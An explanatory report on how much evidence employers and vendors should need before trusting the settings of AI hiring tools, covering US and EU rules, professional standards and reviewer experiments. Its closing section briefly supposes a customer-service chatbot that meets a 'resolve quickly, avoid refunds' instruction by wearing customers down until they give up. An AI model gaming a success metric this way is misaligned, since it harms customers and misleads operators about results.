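New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces a person's hiring decision. An employer or employment agency must have an independent bias audit of the tool, less than a year old, before using it. The auditor calculates each sex, race and ethnic group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

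The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, the call centre could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without showing that any of its settings predicts good service.

Audits can also miss the effects of an operator's own settings. In some circumstances an auditor may use data from several employers that use the same tool, including when the employer in question has never used it. If 19 call centres use sensible settings and the twentieth rejects every applicant with an employment gap, the ratio for the combined data may look fine. Past data would also not reflect the effects of a newly written instruction.

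Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, and Mills notes that these can accrue daily. But enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

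### Connecticut and California

Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. Under it, the call-centre manager cannot blame the software for a discriminatory shortlist, which should encourage employers to check what they have asked the software to do. However, the provision only matters once someone has a discrimination claim.

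California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated hiring systems that took effect in October 2025. Under the rules, a company that performs a function such as screening applicants for an employer counts as the employer's agent, so a vendor may share responsibility. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test for bias, but the rules don't require them to, and such testing doesn't show whether a score predicts job performance. An employer whose tool has a disparate impact may still need to show that the tool's criteria are job-related.

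California's privacy regulator has come closer to asking whether a tool works. From January 2027, larger businesses that use technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in decisions such as hiring must generally let people opt out. A business can refuse opt-outs for a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess whether people can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

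Unlike the federal guidelines, this condition applies even when selection rates are equal. The business using the tool must meet it, so a vendor's good intentions would not be enough. How much it requires will depend on what regulators accept as evidence that a tool "works". If accurately identifying people with three years' experience is enough, the rule will do little about a badly chosen minimum. If the business has to show that people selected this way can do the job better, it will need something like a validity study. A business can also avoid the condition by offering the opt-out or having people make the decisions.

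### Vendors and employers under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It calls the vendor that develops a system the "provider" and the operator that uses it the "deployer". Their main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems.

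| Provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, usually the employer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Follow the provider's instructions for use |
| Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine what the data are supposed to measure | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Monitor the system and report serious problems |
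| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Keep technical documentation and assess compliance before sale | Keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the system |

The provider's duties include something like construct evidence, because developers must consider what their data are assumed to measure. But accuracy is judged against the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. A vendor that says its product ranks applicants by how well they match an employer's criteria can meet the accuracy requirement by matching accurately, without anyone having to show that a criterion such as "no employment gaps" finds good agents. In most cases the vendor can assess its own compliance without an outside auditor.

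A regulator might treat the manager's setting as covered by the deployer's duty to use relevant input data. The Act defines input data as data a system receives and uses to produce its output, which arguably includes a typed instruction. But this reading is uncertain because the provision seems aimed mainly at information about applicants.

An employer also becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

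| What the call centre does | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Types "no employment gaps" into a field the vendor supplies | Deployer |
| Changes weights within limits the vendor planned for | Deployer |
| Retrains the tool on its own staff records, which the vendor had not planned for | Probably a provider, if this affects compliance or changes the purpose |
| Uses a chatbot to rank applicants when its maker did not intend it for hiring | Probably a provider |

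The boundary between deployer and provider depends on whether the vendor anticipated the change, which has little to do with how much the change affects who gets selected. An employer could set a three-year minimum that rejects most good applicants and remain a deployer. A careful employer that improved the objective by retraining a model on reliable performance records might become a provider. This makes some sense, because someone who rebuilds a system can introduce faults its maker never tested for. Still, the ordinary mistake of typing in a poor requirement will rarely trigger the heaviest duties.

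### Professional standards

SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) call for validity evidence whether or not groups are selected at different rates. They would call for evidence to support a three-year minimum even if it excluded men and women equally. Like Binning and Barrett, they treat the different kinds of evidence as support for a single argument.

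In 2023 SIOP published recommendations that apply the same approach to AI-based assessments. They set five criteria: scores should be fair and unbiased, content and scoring should be clearly related to the job, scores should accurately predict later performance or another relevant outcome, scores should be consistent, and developers should document their decisions so that others can check them. Of the rules here, these come closest to covering every step from an operator's goal to the people hired. But they are written mainly for assessments that specialists develop and validate, and they offer less guidance on an instruction that a manager rewrites for every vacancy.

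The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three American associations for education, psychology and measurement, address the operator more directly. Anyone who uses a score in a way that nobody has validated has to justify the new use and collect new evidence if necessary. If a vendor meant its grades only to help recruiters decide whose application to read first, and an employer used them as a pass mark, the employer rather than the vendor would have to justify that use.

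None of these documents has the force of law, but they can influence a court case because expert witnesses cite them and the federal guidelines are meant to be consistent with accepted professional standards. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, courts may look to these documents more often. They also guide psychologists who build or review tests, and a large employer can write them into a vendor contract. The call-centre manager, who has no psychologist and bought the software with a company credit card, has probably never heard of them.

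## How much evidence to demand before an operator's goal is trusted

An employer may choose any lawful goal, such as good service, without proving that it is worthwhile. Evidence matters when the employer turns that goal into settings. People who have thought about this disagree widely about how much evidence to require. The table applies six of their answers to the call centre's three-year minimum.

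| Standard | What the call centre would need |
|---|---|
| Presume that employers' criteria fit the job | A plausible reason |
| Match the evidence to the claim | It depends on what the call centre or its vendor claims |
| Make a validity case before deployment | Written answers about the goal, the data and the applicants, with "don't use it" as a possible result |
| Commission an independent audit | An outsider's examination of the rule and the evidence for it |
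| Treat the rule like any employment test | A job analysis and evidence of validity |
| Refuse predictive tools unless someone justifies them | Nothing, because a typed rule is not a predictive model |

### Presuming that employers are right

Bad hires cost an employer money, and it knows its own work, so it has reason to choose sensible criteria. Presuming it has done so, as the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would in discrimination cases, also costs nothing and causes no delay.

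But employers learn from their mistakes only if they find out about them, and the call-centre manager never meets the good agents the filter turned away. This may be why the insurance company in Shafiq's study kept for years an experience requirement that its own records did not support.

Presuming that employers are right is more reasonable when they describe the work itself than when they say which applicants will do it well. If the manager says agents must calm angry callers, there is little reason to demand a study. But the manager has had far less chance to learn whether people with three years' experience do this better.

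### The same standard as any other test

SIOP holds that an AI assessment needs the same evidence as any other employment test. Tippins and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a random-number generator can cut down a huge pool of applicants in seconds without disadvantaging any group, but is useless for finding good staff. Speed and equal selection rates are therefore not enough to recommend a tool.

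They are less definite about how much evidence is enough. They deliberately leave open, for instance, whether an employer still needs a job analysis when a score already predicts performance well. They also describe how hard it is to persuade line managers to take part in one, especially managers who believe they know the job.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a predictor has to make sense. Tippins and colleagues imagine a model in which theology courses predict success in sales. Some psychologists would use that correlation if it held up in new data. Others would want to know why it exists, because a correlation can result from unfair treatment. For example, past leadership experience might predict managers' ratings partly because companies gave men more chances to lead and also rated them higher.

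Operators' settings usually have the opposite weakness. "No employment gaps" makes sense to the manager who typed it but has no data behind it. Requiring both a good explanation and data showing a correlation would exclude this rule, which has only the explanation, and the theology courses, which have only the correlation. It would also exclude some predictors that work for reasons nobody has discovered.

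### Evidence matched to the claim

Zhao and Wei propose six levels of claim about a recruitment system, each with its own evidence. The examples here apply them to the call centre.

| Level | Example of a claim | Some of the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L1, document | The tool reads employment dates correctly | Accuracy on important fields, with the source of each fact |
| L2, pair | It can tell whether an applicant meets a requirement | A clear definition of the requirement, and error rates for different groups |
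| L3, list | The shortlist contains the applicants who best meet the requirements | How many suitable people it found in the whole pool |
| L4, selection | The people it favours are better suited to the job | Job-related validity, expert review, adverse-impact analysis |
| L5, workflow | The whole process runs safely, including handovers to people | Logs, tests of permissions, records of human corrections |
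| L6, outcome | The company gets better agents who stay | Follow-up of offers, performance and retention |

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. To claim at L6 that the tool caused an improvement, an employer would also need a suitable comparison, such as one created by random assignment. At L4, Zhao and Wei want developers to compare a tool with a good existing method, such as a structured interview, rather than one that is easy to beat.

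This keeps the burden proportionate, since a company that only extracts dates from résumés need not track anyone's career. However, an employer could avoid most of this burden by claiming very little. The vendor says its product matches applicants to the customer's criteria, which is an L2 or L3 claim, and the customer claims nothing, yet the filter still rejects people.

We should close this gap by inferring the claim from how the tool is used. A company that automatically rejects everyone with less than three years' experience is acting as if those people would do the job worse. That is an L4 claim, even if the tool's advertising claims less. Zhao and Wei come close to this view when they write that validity requirements matter more as a tool comes closer to determining who gets access to a job.

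### A case made in advance, and an outside audit

Checklists for responsible AI usually ask whether a team has done everything necessary before release. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, object that this assumes the release will happen. They want people to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and they sketch a set of questions in five parts:

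1. What is the decision, and what is it meant to achieve?
2. Do the available measures capture what the decision-maker cares about?
3. Is there a defensible causal link between each fact used and the outcome?
4. How do the people in the data differ from those the algorithm will judge?
5. How does validity weigh against other considerations, such as efficiency?

One of their prompts is to imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future. The call-centre manager would ask it whether an applicant will serve callers well and still be there in a year. The company has star ratings and leaving dates, but only for people it hired. Writing the manager's question beside the available data shows what is missing before anyone builds the tool.

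Coston and colleagues present this as an outline whose detailed questions still need to be developed with the people who will answer them. A more basic problem is that operators would be judging their own beliefs, so someone convinced that gaps are a sign of unreliability can write a persuasive answer to the third question.

An outside auditor would help provide this evidence. In *Auditing the AI Auditors* (2023), the psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend propose a "psychological audit" with 12 components, which cover the model and its data, how users and applicants understand it, and the quality of the research behind the developer's claims. This is far broader than New York City's audit of selection rates. But an auditor cannot assess instructions that a manager writes after the audit, so audits work best when vendors limit what customers can change.

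### Refusing some predictions altogether

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue for reversing the burden of proof for any system that uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of them, including HireVue's hiring platform.

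Wang and colleagues find concrete or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight systems they examine. A correct prediction may lead to a bad decision. The measured target may differ from the goal, the training data may not match the people judged, and many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Differences in performance between groups are hard to fix technically, proper appeals use up the promised savings, and people game the system. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. *AI cannot predict the future* describes their list of 27 questions, which campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers to check their own.

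The flaw about decisions applies to the call centre. Suppose agents resign in March because the spring rota splits their shifts. A model might accurately predict which applicants will leave, and the company might reject them all, even though changing the rota would have been better.

But Wang and colleagues' definition fits misspecified objectives badly, because it excludes rules that people write by hand and models that imitate past human decisions. Of the call centre's options, it would cover a model trained on who was still there after a year, but not the three-year minimum, a model trained on whom recruiters hired, or, probably, a language model that scores answers against the manager's instruction. Wang and colleagues do not say that tools outside the definition are legitimate, but a regulator who used it as a boundary would place the heaviest burden on the one tool built from outcomes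 and none on the three-year minimum.

Wang and colleagues' point about accuracy also has less force in hiring than in some of their other cases. A welfare agency that cannot predict fraud well can stop accusing people. A call centre with 200 applicants for 40 jobs has to turn most of them away, and a score that correlates 0.20 with the goal still does better than a lottery, even though it predicts poorly for any one person. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. They called these systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, while in the abstract published in 2024 they say that the concerns cause the approach "to fail on its own terms". The burden of proof is the part of their argument worth keeping, and it makes sense to apply it to typed rules too.

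### Whether a human reviewer is safeguard enough

Many employers would say they don't need such evidence because a person checks the tool's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well these checks work. They cite a survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review, so a lot depends on the reviewers.

Their 528 participants completed 1,526 screening exercises for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each exercise, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men whose work histories the researchers had matched for quality. Each participant worked both without AI recommendations and with simulated ones, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For high-status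 jobs with white and Black candidates, the moderately biased AI favoured white candidates in about 84 percent of cases on average, and the severely biased AI always did. For other participants, the direction of the bias was reversed.

Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased AI, they followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time, whichever group it favored. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports roughly 90 percent for severe bias. Experience of hiring or of using AI made no detectable difference. In some circumstances, the recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the chance of choosing candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13 percent, a much smaller effect than the AI's.

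The candidates were about equally good, so participants didn't have to accept a worse one to follow the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a manager would accept a clearly worse applicant, and nobody in it had to work with the people they picked. But applicants near a cut-off are often about equally good, and those are the cases where employers rely on a reviewer's judgement. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) also offers some support from real recruiters, citing research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent advice.

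Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite mistake. Managers who more often overruled a useful test made worse hires. The two results are compatible because people follow bad advice and reject good advice when they have no way to tell them apart.

When an objective is misspecified, the reviewer may be the person who wrote the rule, who would probably agree with what it does. Wilson and colleagues did not study this additional problem.

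To make review useful, Zhao and Wei propose showing the reviewer the request, the filters, the evidence for each criterion and the tool's uncertainty, and giving the reviewer authority to overrule the tool. The software would recommend a rejection and send it in separate steps. Nobody has yet shown that this works in hiring, and they suggest comparing it with ordinary review, giving reviewers the same amount of time for each. They also describe 180 test runs of a hiring process in which a human checkpoint failed to catch every subtle unsupported claim. For the call centre, the most useful addition would be a second reader who did not write the settings and who judges some applications before seeing the scores.

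### Cost, delay and the alternative

Gutierrez and Landers (2024), in *How to Survive the AI Revolution in HR*, advise employers to do their own rigorous research before adopting a tool rather than trust vendors' claims. Both stand to gain from careful testing, since Gutierrez works for the assessment company SHL and Landers advises on and audits such systems, but the advice is sound. Small employers can fairly object that they cannot afford the research.

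Employers that hire more people should spend more on checking. Suppose one standard deviation of performance is worth $8,000 a year, the employer hires the top fifth of applicants, and better settings would raise the correlation with the goal from 0 to 0.20. The top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so each hire would be worth about 0.20 × 1.40 × $8,000, or $2,240, more a year. The call centre's 40 hires would be worth about $90,000 more a year, so a $3,000 check is worthwhile if it has at least a 4 percent chance of leading to the improvement. An employer that hires two people would gain about $4,500 a year, so the same check would need about a 67 percent chance.

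The objection is right about long studies and expensive audits at very small firms, but it is much weaker against a few hours spent rereading old applications. The calculation also leaves out what applicants lose. Vendors can spread the cost of larger studies over many customers. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers behind the reviewer experiment, calls for financial support for assessing the effects of AI systems.

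A better objection is that employers who cannot use an untested tool will go back to recruiters whose judgment is also untested. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends judging decision systems as interventions instead of as isolated predictions, which for an employer means comparing the tool with whatever it would replace. If recruiters skimming résumés do no better than chance, a mediocre tool is an improvement. The answer is to hold both methods to the same standard, as selection psychologists already do when they count interviews as tests. Still, one reason to demand more evidence for a hard filter is that ten recruiters with different prejudices give an applicant more chances than one rule applied without exception.

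Delay also has drawbacks. Gutierrez and Landers point out that a product has often changed by the time independent researchers publish an evaluation of it. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the new application question correlates 0.20 with the goal and a 30 percent chance that it is useless, while the old way of reading applications correlates 0.10. The question's expected correlation is 0.14, so the company does better on average by using it now than by waiting for proof.

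This supports using the question provisionally, as long as the company keeps checking whether it works. If the company interviews only high scorers, it will never find out if the question is useless. It also needs an honest estimate of the odds that the question works. The manager's confidence is not enough for that, because the manager was once just as confident about enthusiasm.

### Narrowing what operators can set

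A vendor could offer a menu of criteria already validated for similar jobs instead of asking each operator for evidence, much as some vendors in the review by Raghavan and colleagues offered a fixed list of competencies. This would suit small employers, because one study could serve hundreds of them. A menu guards against useless criteria and ones that count in the wrong direction, which did the most damage in the earlier example. The manager can safely choose the weights.

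The manager could no longer ask for something the menu lacks, such as knowing how to rescue a call in its first ten seconds. A mistake in the menu would also affect every customer. Until someone has tested a manager's addition, the vendor could let it affect only the order in which the manager reads applications.

A locked default is a milder restriction. For example, the tool might not reject anyone automatically until the operator unlocks that function and writes down a reason. Such a default needs as much scrutiny as any other setting, because operators may not know what a default does. Some recruiters did not know that LinkedIn was filtering applicants by country.

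Warnings are the least intrusive safeguard. When the manager types "no employment gaps", the software could show that the rule would have rejected 62 of the last 200 applicants. Zhao and Wei describe a list of gendered wording, built from 53,786 Chinese job advertisements, that can be used to flag an advertisement before publication. Nobody has shown that rewording the advertisements changes who gets hired. They also describe a planned system at the UK's Department for Education that would run 11 checks on apprenticeship vacancies, send samples to staff based on risk, and pass a vacancy to a person when a check fails. A warning may catch a careless rule, but someone who believes in the rule can click past the warning.

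The tool can also abstain and refer an application to a person. Zhao and Wei recommend reporting two figures:

Coverage = applications the tool decides / all applications

Selective risk = errors among the applications it decides, weighted by severity / applications it decides

Suppose the tool would misjudge 24 of 200 answers if it scored them all. If every error counts equally, that is a risk of 12 percent. The tool is confident about 150 of the answers and misjudges 9 of those. If it refers the other 50 to the manager, coverage falls to 75 percent and risk falls to 6 percent. At three minutes per answer, the manager has two and a half hours of reading.

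Abstention reduces errors in applying an instruction but doesn't correct a bad instruction. A tool can identify an employment gap with complete certainty even if the instruction about gaps is a bad one. To help with misspecification, it would have to refer cases in which the operator's intent is unclear, such as an applicant who took a year off to care for a parent.

No published study appears to have compared these restrictions with a requirement for evidence. The two probably work best together, because a menu is only as reliable as the studies supporting it, and few operators will produce their own studies.

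### A graduated scheme for the call centre

The scheme below is an illustration, not a published standard. Zhao and Wei supply the idea of matching evidence to claims, Coston and colleagues supply the questions to answer before use, and Wang and colleagues place the burden on whoever deploys the tool. The kinds of validity evidence come from SIOP and from Tippins and colleagues. The grading by stakes, number of applicants and reversibility, and the choice of what each setting needs, were invented for this example.

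| Setting and use | Stakes, numbers and reversibility | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Right to work, automatic rejection | High stakes, but the law leaves no choice | A clear question, and a way to correct a wrong answer |
| New application question, to decide whom to read first | Low stakes, 200 applicants, and the manager can undo it the same day | A written reason, a trial on old applications, and a check that scores are stable |
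| New application question, with a pass mark | High stakes, and nobody reads the rejected applications | All of the above, plus agreement between scores and mock calls, and a plan to sample rejected applicants and follow hires |
| Enthusiasm in cover letters, with a pass mark | As above | Evidence that the score measures enthusiasm and that agents need it |
| Three-year minimum, automatic rejection | As above | Outcomes from this call centre or a closely similar employer |
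| No employment gaps, automatic rejection | As above, and other employers may reject the same people | Outcomes, plus a check on which groups the rule excludes |
| Any of these as the vendor's default for 50 call centres | High stakes, 10,000 applicants, and hard to undo | A pooled outcome study and an independent audit |

The call centre could start using the new question immediately to sort applications. It would have to switch off the three-year minimum and the rule about gaps, because it has no outcome evidence for them and hires too few people to produce any soon. The manager could still see the information behind both rules when reading an application. The standard is deliberately stricter for rules that reject people automatically, because they also remove the evidence that would show they were wrong.

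The number of applicants matters because a bad rule does more harm when many employers use it. A call centre with 40 jobs and 200 applicants has to reject 160 people whatever rule it uses. But suppose a quarter of the applicants would make good agents, and the rule about gaps rejects 40 percent of those. At one call centre, that is 20 people, who can apply elsewhere. If 50 call centres use the same default, it is 1,000 people, and they will face the same rule when they apply to the others.

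The manager can read every application in about ten hours at three minutes each, which is tedious but possible. Large employers can't do this. Tippins and colleagues mention one that received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs, and spending one minute on each would take one person more than 1,000 working days. Such an employer has to reject some applicants automatically, but it also hires enough people to study its rejection rules properly.

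The scheme is weakest where it separates sorting applications from rejecting them. If the manager reads only the top 50, the ranking in effect rejects everyone below them, as happened to the red applicants at the employer the ICO described. The call centre would therefore have to record how far down the list someone read, and classify the setting by that rather than by what the manager intended.

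### Lending, child welfare and customer service

Operators outside hiring also configure AI systems that other companies built. Wang and colleagues list hiring alongside lending, bail, health care and child welfare, and Coston and colleagues take most of their examples from public agencies. The table compares some of these settings with a hypothetical customer-service chatbot that a company instructs in plain language.

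| System | Goal | Recorded outcome | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Good agents who stay | Ratings and leaving dates | How rejected applicants would have done |
| Lending model | Loans to people who can repay | Repayment | Whether declined applicants would have repaid |
| Child-welfare screening | Protecting children from harm | Later reports, or removal from home | Harm nobody reported, and what would have happened without an investigation |
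| Customer-service chatbot | Solving customers' problems | Closed conversations and star ratings | Whether the customer gave up |

Lending is the closest match to hiring, but its outcome is clearer because a borrower either repays or doesn't, while two supervisors can disagree about whether an agent is good. But the lender sees repayment only for loans it approved. Coston and colleagues cite a study in which differences in a model's predictions between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. A lender could learn more by approving a few small loans at random near its cut-off, as the call centre could with interviews.

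In child welfare, the agency's decision changes the outcome it wants to predict. A family that receives help after an investigation may do well because of that help. A model trained without accounting for the help may rate such families as low-risk, and the agency would then stop investigating the families it could help most. Hiring has a mild version of this problem when managers give more support to agents with high scores.

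Evidence from one place can fail in another in these fields too. The health-software company Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, but a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. A tool for bail decisions was based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Its risk thresholds led courts in those places to detain too many people. An operator who sets a cut-off therefore needs local evidence, even if the vendor's study was very large.

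The chatbot's difficulty is the reverse of the call centre's, because the company can collect data quickly but lacks a good definition of success. A comparison of two instructions that would take the call centre 19 years of hiring needs only a day of a busy chatbot's conversations, and the company can assign customers to either version at random. But if the operator writes "resolve conversations quickly and avoid unnecessary refunds", the chatbot may close more conversations because customers stop arguing. A thousand five-star ratings would not show whether customers' problems were solved, since those who gave up may not have left a rating. The company would learn more by telephoning fifty customers a week later and asking them.
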